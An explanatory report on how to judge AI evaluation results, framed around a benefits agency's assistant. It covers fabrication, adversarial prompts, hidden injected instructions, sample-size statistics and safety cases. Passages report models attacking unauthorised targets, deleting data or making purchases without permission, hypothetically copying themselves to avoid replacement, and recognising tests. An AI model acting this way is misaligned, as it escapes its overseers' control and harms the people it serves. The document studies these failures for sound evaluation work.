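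Fabrication is therefore a lasting limitation as long as developers train and select models on scores that treat a wrong answer the same as an honest refusal. Well-known tests still worked this way in late 2026. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems run by the research organisation Epoch AI, a model's score is the share of problems it solves. Letting a model search for information reduces fabrication, but such grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing useful.

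How often a model fabricates depends heavily on the question. Large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, but they are likely to invent the telephone number of a small housing office, because it may appear only once in the agency's archive. The agency would therefore learn little from a single published rate for the general-purpose model.

The agency could instead measure the rate on its own questions, using a check that Kalai and colleagues suggest. Caseworkers would write 200 questions about obscure facts and ask each one twice, telling the assistant to answer only if it is more than 50% confident the first time and more than 90% confident the second. Suppose it answers 150 questions at the lower threshold and gets 45 wrong, then answers 60 at the higher one and gets 4 wrong. It is right 70% of the time and then 93% of the time, so it meets both thresholds. If it instead answers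 150 and gets 45 wrong both times, changing the threshold has had no effect, and the agency should not rely on the assistant to say when it is unsure.

### Inputs designed to cause errors

Someone who wants a model to fail can search for a message that makes it fail. A good average performance gives very little protection against this, and the reason is simple arithmetic. The average loss is the sum, over all possible inputs, of each input's probability times its loss. No single term can be larger than the total, so all the average guarantees about a particular input is:

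loss on that input ≤ average loss / probability of that input

If the average loss is 0.5 and half of all claimants send the same message, the loss on that message can be at most 1. But if a message has a one-in-a-billion chance of turning up in ordinary use, the loss on it could be as high as 500 million, so the average sets no practical limit. An attacker can choose messages that ordinary claimants would almost never send.

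Attackers can also combine changes that are individually too small to matter. Suppose a simple image classifier adds up 10,000 brightness values, each multiplied by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01. Randomly raising or lowering each value by 0.01 moves the total by only about 0.01, because most of the changes cancel out. An attacker who knows the weights can choose the direction of each change so that they all add up, which moves the total by 1, or 100 times as much. A tester who adds random noise of the same size to pictures would never see a change that large.

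An attacker can try many wordings of a text request. Suppose the assistant mishandles one in 10,000 ways of phrasing a certain request. Ordinary claimants will hardly ever notice. But a program that tries 50,000 phrasings at random has a 99.3% chance of finding one that works, and a search that learns from near misses may need far fewer. The attacker can then post the successful message online, and the assistant will fail for everyone who copies it, even though it handles 99.99% of phrasings correctly.

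Developers can add known attacks to the training data, which makes those attacks less likely to work. But training still minimises average error, now over data that includes known attacks, so the gap between average and worst-case performance is a lasting limitation. Better models may make successful attacks rarer or harder to find, but the agency should still assume that some message will succeed and limit the damage it could do. A claimant might try to get written confirmation of a payment they are not entitled to, or a landlord might hide an instruction to the assistant in a letter that a tenant uploads. If ordinary software prevents the assistant from approving payments or opening other people's records, neither trick can make it do so.

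### Weaknesses that faded

In 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". It answered 2 or 3 each time. Other companies' models did no better, with some answers as high as 7. Part of the difficulty is that models receive text as tokens, in this case D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, from the same company, writes out its reasoning. It spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one.

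This case shows that the test can mislead. The miscounting went away while developers were still using tokens, because reasoning gave models a way around the problem. Someone who blamed tokens and saw that they were still in use would have wrongly expected the weakness to last. Anyone who finds that a cause is still present should therefore also ask whether a newer method lets the model avoid its effects.

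The finding about "A is B" needs the same caution. Berglund, Tong and colleagues reported in *The Reversal Curse* (2023) that models trained on a fact stated in one order often could not answer a question that needed the other order. This is understandable, because the models were trained to predict the next token. Training on "Form 27 is the appeal form" makes "the appeal form" more likely after "Form 27", but does not directly make "Form 27" more likely after a question about appealing. Developers still use next-token prediction, and in September 2025 Kalai and colleagues included this weakness among the causes of hallucination that researchers cite.

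The weakness concerns facts that a model has to recall from training. If the sentence about Form 27 is in the prompt, a model can use it in either direction. The agency could ask the assistant about 50 forms, each by number and by purpose, with and without the official guidance. If the assistant does worse only when asked by purpose without the guidance, supplying the guidance every time will solve the problem without retraining the model.

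AI models have quickly become much better at research mathematics. When Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of FrontierMath in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that it could no longer separate the best models. The low score in 2025 reflected a passing limitation. A computer can check the final answers to such problems, so they were well suited to reinforcement learning. This is easier to see in hindsight, but people could have identified it in July 2025.

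Mathematics also sets some limits that no model can overcome. Kalai and colleagues note that no program on an ordinary computer, however capable, can break the laws of computational complexity, which describe how much calculation a problem needs. If decrypting a message takes more calculation than any computer could do, the right response is "I don't know". But most practical ciphers rely on problems that are believed to be hard and have not been proved so, so anyone assessing a model should check whether the limit has been proved.

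Even specialists who expect rapid progress can find their estimates out of date within weeks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes about half the time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes a forecast made on 14 January 2026, when the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks was about five hours. Cotra's central estimate for the end of the year was 24 hours. By 5 March, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra thought the forecast was much too low.

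In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported time horizons of up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks. This is close to Cotra's original January forecast, which may have been about right after all, although the tasks differ and the figures are not strictly comparable. Even so, a judge who had written down "cannot do more than five hours' work" would have been wrong by March.

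These figures are rough. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that uncertainty about how long people take to complete tasks could move time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 27-hour horizon could therefore be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. The doubling rate was much more stable, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

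Multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for the models hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Someone who extrapolated from how quickly models made the first jump would have expected the second too soon.

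Limitations that reflect a model's size and methods may now be disappearing faster than before. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined OpenAI's figures for 13 models, all measured on the same held-out code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The loss measures only how well the models predict OpenAI's own code, not whether they have become less likely to fabricate. Still, the faster fall is a good reason to date every item in a list of weaknesses and to retest the older ones.

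### Checkable and open-ended tasks

Reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm, as when choosing a research direction. This suggests that models will improve faster at tasks that are easy to check. Much of the evidence from late 2026 supports that, but people disagree about how large the gap is and how long it will last.

METR's November update included some tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people they had tested on coding and optimisation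 tasks, and that models were improving on the tasks that are hard to score.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. They asked AI agents to carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the exercise with better models.

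Both sets of results are good evidence that models are still weak at this kind of work, but much weaker evidence about the direction of change. One round of rejected papers cannot show that a gap is growing. A count of useful designs stays at zero while models go from hopeless to nearly good enough, so it could miss a great deal of progress and then rise suddenly.

Todd (2026) argues in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress* that critics confuse AI being worse at some tasks with AI improving slowly at them. Todd thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to check, because checkability is a matter of degree and skills learned on checkable tasks partly carry over. Todd accepts that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average.

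These positions are closer than they sound, because a constant delay can look like a growing gap. Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. Suppose open-ended tasks follow the same trend two years behind. Time horizons double about 6.7 times in two years, which multiplies them by roughly 100, so when models can do 27-hour checkable tasks, they can do open-ended tasks of only about 16 minutes. A year later, both figures are ten times higher, at about 270 hours and just under 3 hours. The gap has grown from about 27 hours to nearly 270, although the delay is still two years. To settle the dispute, researchers would need to give the same open-ended tasks to several generations of models and have people grade the results without knowing which model produced them.

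Results from real workplaces also fall short of test scores. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work, including the two at the top of its index of AI capabilities, and none met the standard it expects of employees. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates based on METR's results with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about AI use inside their companies. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the task lengths estimated from METR's results were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. These ratios are a commentator's calculation and depend on extrapolation, so they are less reliable than Epoch's direct trial. Neither comparison isolates the effect of checkability, because real work also differs from tests in other ways, such as unclear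 instructions and missing background information.

By the test for lasting limitations, models should keep improving more slowly on open-ended tasks while developers depend on automatic checks, but that does not mean they will stay bad at them. A program can check the benefits assistant's payment calculations but not its advice on whether to appeal, and the outcome of an appeal may take months. If the supplier moves to a newer general-purpose model next year, the agency should expect the calculations to improve more than the advice. Caseworkers will need to judge a fresh sample of the advice themselves, because better calculations are not evidence of better advice.

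## Deciding how much a test result shows

Suppose caseworkers check the assistant's replies to 1,000 new questions for advice that could lead a claimant to lose their home, and find none. This suggests that such advice is rare, but it doesn't entitle the supplier to report that the assistant never gives it, because a rare failure could easily not appear in 1,000 replies.

If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*) to the power of *n*. The usual upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of happening:

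(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3, and statisticians call the result the rule of three. With 1,000 clean trials, the agency can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.3%. If the assistant answers 100,000 questions a month, it could still give up to about 300 dangerous answers. The real number may be far lower, or zero, but this test cannot show that.

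Ruling out rarer failures takes much larger tests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that an evaluator needs 2,995 trials with no failures to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, and 29,956 to rule out 1 in 10,000. The largest of the eight widely used test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 items.

Failures this rare do occur in current models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the new model redid the last step of 54,218 past coding tasks from the company's own staff in a simulation. A monitoring model flagged 34 of the results as seriously misaligned, a category that includes deleting stored data without asking. The older GPT-5.6 Sol got 73 flags on the same tasks. With only 1,000 of the tasks, the chance of seeing no flags would have been 53% for the new model and 26% for the old one, so a small test could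 easily have missed the difference.

We can also judge a result by how far it should change someone's mind. Suppose the agency initially thinks two failure rates are equally likely: 1 in 1,000, which it would not accept, and 1 in 2,000, which it would. The chance of getting 1,000 answers with none dangerous is 37% at the higher rate and 61% at the lower one. Such a result therefore reduces the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 38%. If the caseworkers had found one dangerous answer, that probability would have risen only to 55%.

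The same clean run is strong evidence about more common failures. If the failure rate is either 1 in 100 or 1 in 200, the run divides the odds of the higher rate by about 150. Kaur concludes from calculations like these that current tests are large enough for common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones. An agency that considers a wrong approval 100 times as bad as a needless delay should want odds of 100 to 1 in favour of the lower rate before approving. Starting from even odds, it would need 915 clean trials to favour 1 in 200 over 1 in 100 that strongly, and 9,204 to favour 1 in 2,000 over 1 in 1,000.

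### Trials that repeat one another

The rule of three assumes independent trials, but testers often write a few dozen questions and reword each one many times. If the assistant handles one wording properly, it will probably handle the others, so the extra wordings add less information than new questions would. The standard correction divides the number of trials by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

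Here *m* is the number of wordings per question, and ρ measures how closely the results for one question agree. If the caseworkers used 40 questions with 25 wordings each, and ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so their 1,000 trials are equivalent to about 294 independent ones. The upper bound rises from 0.3% to about 1%, or 1,000 dangerous answers a month. Kaur describes this as a rough approximation, but the bound always rises.

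The meaning of a test result also depends on whether the report counts prompts or answers. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's report on Claude 2, which found bad behaviour on 4 of 328 prompts. The team had generated five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in total, but did not report how many were bad. About half the answers to one of the four prompts were bad. A user receives a single answer to a prompt, so the report leaves out the rate that matters to users, which is the share of answers that were bad.

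A model can give different answers to the same prompt because it usually picks each token partly at random. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared single answers from a small Llama model with the majority verdict over 20 answers to the same prompt. A single answer agreed with that majority 92.5% of the time, and a majority of three agreed about 95% of the time. The study recommends sampling at least three answers per prompt, and more when the stakes are high.

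A majority verdict is the wrong standard for a serious failure, however. If the assistant gives dangerous advice in one of every 20 replies to a question, the majority verdict is that it is safe, and three attempts would miss the problem 86% of the time. Turning down the randomness may not remove such failures. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found a failure rate of about 5.5% in a small Gemma model at the most conservative setting. The agency should repeat its most important questions many times, count every bad reply, and account for replies to the same question being related.

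The number of expected failures also depends on the definition of failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate under each of three definitions by the expected number of queries. The strictest definition covers only harmful answers, the next adds failures to refuse, and the broadest adds gibberish. One model, GPT-OSS, produced gibberish 6.1% of the time. At the agency's volume, this would add about 6,100 failures a month under the broadest definition and none under the other two.

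### Holding back requirements as well as questions

Caseworkers can ask the assistant many questions and still test only the requirements somebody thought of. A supplier who knows that the agency checks advice on evictions can train the assistant to do well on evictions without improving its other advice. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest treating each requirement as a sample from a wider population, as ordinary testing treats questions, and checking whether success extends to requirements that were not used in training. They call their framework Aligned-PAC, after the "probably approximately correct" guarantees of learning theory.

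In this framework, a requirement has a loss, a distribution of examples and a threshold for acceptable average loss. One requirement might be that no more than 5% of answers to people facing eviction are misleading. The loss is then 1 for a misleading answer and 0 for any other, the examples are questions about evictions, and the threshold is 0.05. The size of a violation is:

violation = (average loss − threshold)² if the loss is above the threshold, and 0 otherwise

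If 25% of the eviction answers are misleading, the violation is 0.20 squared, or 0.04. If 2% are misleading, the violation is zero, and reducing the rate further gains nothing. Excellent answers about payment dates therefore cannot make up for bad ones about evictions, the way they can when training uses a single average.

The misalignment gap compares the requirements used in training with the whole population:

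misalignment gap = average violation in the population − average violation in training

Suppose the assistant meets every requirement it was trained on, but only 60% of the requirements in the population, and misses the other 40% by 50 percentage points each. Its average squared violation is 0 in training and 0.4 × 0.5² = 0.10 in the population, so the gap is 0.10. A small gap is reassuring only if the violations in training are also small, because an assistant that does equally badly on both groups has a gap of zero.

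The simplest way to estimate the gap is to draw *N* requirements at random from the population, test the model on *k* new examples of each, and average the violations. The evaluator then does the same with *N* random draws from the training requirements, which may include repeats, and subtracts the second average from the first. To keep the error within ε, except with probability δ, it is enough to take:

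*N* = 8 × ln(4/δ) / ε² and *k* = 1/ε, both rounded up

For an error of ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the test uses 3,506 fresh requirements and 10 examples of each. Testing both groups takes 2 × 3,506 × 10 = 70,120 examples.

Half of the permitted error allows for chance in which requirements are chosen, and the other half allows for the small number of examples per requirement. With only ten examples, an assistant exactly at a threshold will sometimes appear to be over it and sometimes under it. Only appearing over it counts as a violation, so the errors do not cancel out and the average comes out too high.

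An error of 0.1 is large because the violations are squared. If an assistant met all its training requirements but missed nearly all others by 30 percentage points, its gap would be about 0.09, and the estimate could still be zero. Reducing the error to 0.01 would take about 350,000 fresh requirements and 70 million examples.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also describe an estimator that needs fewer examples than the simple method when the permitted error ε is very small. It tests most requirements on very few examples and uses a smaller number of thorough tests to correct the resulting bias. The total number of examples grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε³. But with the large constants in their proof, the estimator needs about 4 million examples at an error of 0.1, and it needs fewer than the simple method only at errors below about 0.0015, where both need billions. They also prove that, in the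 worst case, every method needs a number of fresh requirements that grows with 1/ε².

Another of their results is more practical for the agency. It limits how many requirements the model misses badly, rather than estimating the gap. The agency draws 60 requirements at random, tests 35 examples of each, and accepts the assistant only if it meets the threshold on all 60. It can then be 95% confident that the assistant falls more than 10 percentage points short of the threshold on at most 10% of the population of requirements. This takes 2,100 examples, about as many as the caseworkers have already marked. The rule of three would give a limit of 5% for 60 clean trials. The limit here is twice that because testing 35 examples guarantees only a 50% chance of exposing a badly missed requirement.

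The drawback is that a good assistant will often fail. Suppose every threshold is 5% and the assistant's true error rate is 3% on every requirement. It has practically no chance of passing all 60, because two errors in 35 examples are enough to fail a requirement. It would need a true error rate of about 0.5% to have an even chance.

These results hold for models of any size or design, but they depend on how the evaluator runs the test. The model must be fixed before the evaluator draws the requirements, and the requirements and examples must be independent random draws. If the supplier sees the results and retrains the assistant, the agency needs a new draw. Researchers also don't yet know when training on some requirements carries over to others, since training may not fully determine how a model behaves on the rest.

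The guarantees cover only the population that the evaluator sampled from, and somebody has to decide what belongs in it. The agency could ask caseworkers, housing charities and claimants to write 600 requirements and then draw 60. A clean result would be consistent with the assistant badly missing up to 60 of the 600, and all of those could concern people fleeing violence. The agency could put those requirements on a separate list with a stricter limit, but it would have to judge which harms to tolerate, which can't be settled by a theorem. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI agent could propose requirements, though they warn that it might have the same blind spots as the model under test.

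### From the test to everyday use

Distribution shift can make a statistical bound almost worthless. Suppose 10% of next year's questions come from kinds of claimant who do not appear in the tests. The 1,000 clean replies limit the failure rate to 0.3% on the other 90% and place no limit on the rest. In the worst case, the overall rate is:

(0.90 × 0.3%) + (0.10 × 100%) = 10.27%

That is 10,270 dangerous answers a month instead of 300. Nobody would expect the assistant to fail every new claimant, but the reason to expect better has to come from other evidence, such as how it was trained.

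Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. The test prompts were 3.1 to 3.5 times as similar to each other as to the real messages. Those messages came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how well the tests resemble real attacks, as their designers meant them to.

A test that doesn't match ordinary use can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI built many of the tests in its GPT-6 Astra report from conversations that earlier models had handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Multiplying one of those rates by 100,000 questions a month would greatly overstate the number of errors to expect.

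Tests of what looks like the same rule can give different results. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra very hard hacking exercises with a tempting second target nearby that the model was not supposed to attack. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model went beyond the authorised target in "0% of cases", compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the system card, OpenAI cautions that this result is limited evidence about other tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute ran a different simulation, in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The model attacked targets outside its task in 60 of 499 attempts, or 12%. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it still did so in 2 of 500.

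A report of a 0% failure rate should also give the number of attempts, because no failures in 30 attempts would be consistent with a true failure rate of almost 10%.

The agency wants claimants to get the help they are entitled to. The accuracy of the assistant's answers is only an indirect measure of this, because a claimant could misunderstand a correct answer. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes tests of a model's outputs from tests of its effect on people. To test the effect on people, the agency could give some volunteers the assistant and others the existing guidance, then count how many in each group complete the right form. CSET warns that differences between participants can outweigh the effect of the model. In one study of planning for biological attacks, participants' expertise mattered more than whether they had access to a language model.

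### Test questions the model has already seen

A model can also do well on a test because the questions, or close copies of them, were in its training data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a hacking test that the company built from software flaws of the previous three months, because exposure to older flaws might have affected results on existing tests.

The supplier kept its 2,000 test questions out of training, but caseworkers often paste in standard replies, so many of those questions may have near-copies among the 20,000 training examples. Suppose 40% do, and the assistant gets 99% of these right. Its accuracy on the others is then:

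(0.95 − 0.40 × 0.99) / 0.60 = 0.923

The error rate on new questions would be 7.7% instead of 5%. The supplier can check this by searching the training set for close matches to each test question and reporting separate error rates for questions with and without matches.

### Tests that miss what a model can do

A test for a dangerous ability can make a model look less capable than it is. The model may refuse to answer, or lack a tool it would have in real use. The result also depends heavily on the scaffold, the software around a model that supplies information, runs its tools and organises its reasoning. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) cites an experiment with an older model in which a different scaffold raised success on a number puzzle from about 7% to as much as 74%.

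A model that refuses to answer a question may still be able to answer it, so refusals should be treated separately from wrong answers. OpenAI counts refusals as successes in its biology tests to get an upper bound on ability. If a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 30 wrong and refuses 20, its score is 70% instead of 50%. This adjustment can also mislead. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* argues that a few large jumps in GPT-6 Astra's scores probably came from counting refusals as successes and not from greater ability.

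Testers can also fail to find a fault because they did not look hard enough. Kaur recommends a positive control, which means trying the same procedure on a model known to have the fault. After one unsuccessful search, the odds that the assistant has the fault are multiplied by:

(1 − chance of finding it in a faulty model) / (1 − chance of reporting it in an acceptable model)

If testers find the fault in 90% of attempts on a faulty model and wrongly report it in 10% of attempts on an acceptable one, a search that finds nothing multiplies the odds that the model is faulty by 0.1 / 0.9, so they fall to a ninth of what they were. If testers wrongly report the fault in 85% of attempts on an acceptable model, the multiplier is 0.1 / 0.15, and the odds fall by only a third. The success rate on the faulty model is 90% in both cases, so judging how much a failed search shows also requires the rate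 of false reports.

The agency could give its testers a copy of the assistant that had learned to guess on hard questions, without telling them which version it was. If they do not notice the guessing, their approval of the final version is weak evidence that it does not guess. A tester who sends a hundred messages, each building on the last reply, has made only one attempt.

Results also depend on the version of the model and the instructions it is given. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplaces with many chances to make mistakes such as unauthorised purchases. GPT-5.6 Sol caused harmful outcomes in 18.8% of cases, but in 8.0% when it had a written policy on when to ask for permission. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes several versions of one model with different safeguards. With the filters outside the model turned off, an early version rarely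 refused a set of risky biology requests, while an updated version refused them all. The versions with full safeguards also refused them all.

### Describing an action and taking it

Many safety tests are questionnaires that describe a situation in a few sentences, ask the model what it would do, and often offer a choice of answers. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that the answers are a poor guide to how the same model behaves as an agent.

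In their example, a model reads in a questionnaire that its developer will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and is asked whether it will. An agent in that position would receive a stream of office chat, a fire safety policy, some files and an email that mentions the replacement in passing. Nobody would point out the moral question or list the options. The agent could also take many small steps, see the result of each and change its plan, so a harmful course of action might consist of steps that each look innocent. The scaffold would also prompt it to plan and give it a memory.

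Some direct evidence suggests that the difference matters. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite studies in which models refused harmful requests in a chat but often carried them out as agents, without any special prompt to get round their training. They also point out that models often change their answers when someone rewords a question without changing its meaning. If a model gives two different accounts of what it would do in the same situation, at least one must be wrong. They accept that the evidence is preliminary and that it is still unclear how far questionnaire answers carry over to agents.

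The objection is weaker when the product only produces text. To find out whether the benefits assistant tells people about their right to appeal, a caseworker can send it a claimant's message and read the reply, which is the behaviour being tested. Asking it "Would you tell a claimant about appeals?" would be a questionnaire, which is a worse test and takes no less effort. If the supplier later lets the assistant open records, the agency should set up dummy records, have a tester pose as a landlord asking for a tenant's details, and check the log to see which files the assistant opened.

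Some models can recognise when someone is testing them, and good behaviour in a test the model has recognised is weaker evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports, citing OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did.

### Questions to ask about a score

Published reports often leave out the numbers a reader needs. Kaur looked at nine documents from leading developers and found only one harm rate with exact counts of both failures and trials. None of the documents reported how closely related the trials were.

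Scores can also change after publication or depend on an adjustment. OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's health scores 19 days after releasing the model because it had set up the tests incorrectly. Longer answers tend to score higher on these tests, so OpenAI deducts points for length. On the version for clinicians, it deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, which lowers the model's score from 68.2 to 64.7.

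The agency can put the following questions to its supplier about the 95%:

| Question | What it might learn |
|---|---|
| What counted as a failure, and who decided? | Caseworkers accepted answers that gave the right rule but named the wrong form |
| How many independent trials were there, and how many failed? | 100 of 2,000 answers were wrong, but many of the questions were nearly identical |
| How did the testers choose the questions? | They drew them from an archive of people who had used the old web form |
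| Could the model have learned from the same questions or close copies? | The same standard replies appear in the training and test sets |
| Which version did they test, with what instructions, tools and filters? | The supplier has compressed the model since the test |
| Would the testers have found a serious fault? | Nobody has tried them on a version with a known fault |
| Did the model act, or describe what it would do? | It wrote real answers but had no access to records |
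| What other tests did the supplier run, and has it corrected any results? | It ran four tests and reported the best one |

The agency should also ask to see the 100 wrong answers. A hundred wrong form numbers and a hundred missed appeal deadlines give the same score, but the missed deadlines would harm far more people. It should then count how many of the 2,000 questions concerned the situations it worries about most. If one question in a thousand is about an imminent eviction, the test contained about two. Even if the assistant answered both correctly, its error rate on evictions could be as high as 78% by the exact formula (the approximation 3/*n* does not work for so few trials).

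## Setting the judgement out as a formal safety argument

The agency can learn very little about how the assistant handles evictions from two eviction questions in a test of 2,000. But the agency also knows what the reward favoured, which claimants never used the old web form, and how the assistant behaved when testers changed the rules. It needs a way to combine all this into one decision. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. They begin with a hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways a system could cause harm and for their causes.

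*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. An out-of-date savings limit is a hazard, and its risk depends on how many claimants would act on it and how much they would lose.

### Two ways to search for hazards

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works from the bottom up. As *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) describes it, analysts go through the component failures and predict the impact of each. They usually score every failure mode from 1 to 10 for severity, for how often it occurs and for how hard it is to detect. Multiplying the three scores gives a risk priority number. For the benefits assistant, with invented scores, the result might be:

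| Failure mode | Severity | Occurrence | Difficulty of detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the wrong appeal deadline | 8 | 4 | 9 | 288 |
| Uses last year's savings limit | 7 | 5 | 6 | 210 |
| Stops responding | 3 | 5 | 1 | 15 |

Knowledge of training can change these scores before anyone has seen a failure. Once the agency learns that the reward favoured guessing, it might raise the occurrence score for wrong deadlines from 4 to 7, which raises the product of the three scores from 288 to 504. The scores are rough, and multiplying them can rank a disastrous failure too low. A failure that scores 10 for severity and 2 for each of the others gets 40, while one that scores 4 on everything gets 64, so the team should review the most severe failures separately. Language models can help to draft such a table, but *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced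 Systems Engineering* (2025) notes that the models' scores are inconsistent and that people need to check them.

In slides published by INCOSE, a systems engineering society, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson objects that FMEA and similar tools are 40 to 65 years old and are based on the assumption that accidents come from component failures. Her alternative, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), treats safety as a problem of control. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft whose legs vibrate as they unfold during a landing. The vibration sets off the touchdown signal, so the computer disables the thrusters in mid-air. The craft crashes, even though the computer responded to the signal as programmed.

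*From Silos to Systems* (2024) sets out the four steps of STPA. The agency would first name the losses it wants to prevent, such as a claimant losing their home, and the hazards that lead to them. It would then draw the control structure, in which policy staff update the guidance, a search tool passes it to the assistant, the assistant advises claimants, and caseworkers handle referrals and complaints.

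The next step is to look for unsafe control actions. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) suggests asking, for every action, whether harm could result if it were missing, wrong, badly timed, out of order, too long or cut short. For example, the assistant might not mention the appeal deadline to a claimant whose payments have just stopped, and the claimant could then lose the right to appeal. A safeguard can also be unsafe, for example if a filter blocks correct answers. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) warns that timing errors may be especially hard to correct when an AI system acts faster than the people supervising it.

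The last step is to work out how each unsafe action could happen. Suppose policy staff change a deadline on Monday, but the search tool refreshes its copy of the guidance only on Fridays. On Wednesday the assistant accurately repeats the outdated text that the tool retrieves, and the claimant misses the deadline. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, describe a similar case, in which a maintenance assistant retrieves an old procedure, a language model presents it as current and a technician follows it. An FMEA could also catch this, if the analysts thought to list "out-of-date copy" as a failure of the search tool. STPA makes it harder to overlook because analysts have to identify what information each decision depends on. This takes a lot of expert time, so engineers mainly use STPA where lives are at stake.

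### When nobody wrote the specification

Both methods are harder to apply to a component that has learned its behaviour. An ordinary benefits calculator has a specification, and any output that departs from it is a failure, but nobody wrote a full specification for the assistant's advice. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, point out that machine learning typically replaces the detailed specification with representative data. A reviewer might notice a rule missing from a document, but is much less likely to notice that a kind of claimant is missing from 20,000 answers. The assistant will still produce an answer for that kind of claimant.

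Dividing the system into parts, as safety arguments usually do, is also harder with a language model. An engineer can replace a valve and retest mainly the pipes around it, but a language model has no separate component for appeals, and training it on one subject can change its behaviour on others. Duplicating the assistant may also help less than expected. If the assistant gets 5% of deadlines wrong and a second system, failing independently, misses 5% of those errors, only 0.25% of deadlines are wrong and uncaught. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so a second copy of the assistant could miss far more than 5% of the errors.

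Analysts can start with the failure modes covered so far. For each thing the assistant does, they can ask whether a bad version would have scored well in training, whether an easier rule would have fitted the same examples, and whether later training could have changed the behaviour. They also have to decide what counts as a failure. Pan and colleagues say a system behaves correctly when it recognises that it lacks support for an answer and passes the question to a person, but the supplier's reward gave no credit for such referrals.

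### What a safety case contains

A safety case has three main parts: claims about the system or its surroundings, data that serves as evidence for them, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims. Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree, with the main claim at the top and test results or records at the bottom. The branches also state the context and assumptions the argument depends on. According to Feakins and colleagues, the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and by 2014 about three-quarters of UK military aircraft had one in a standard notation for such trees. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since made safety cases part of their safety frameworks.

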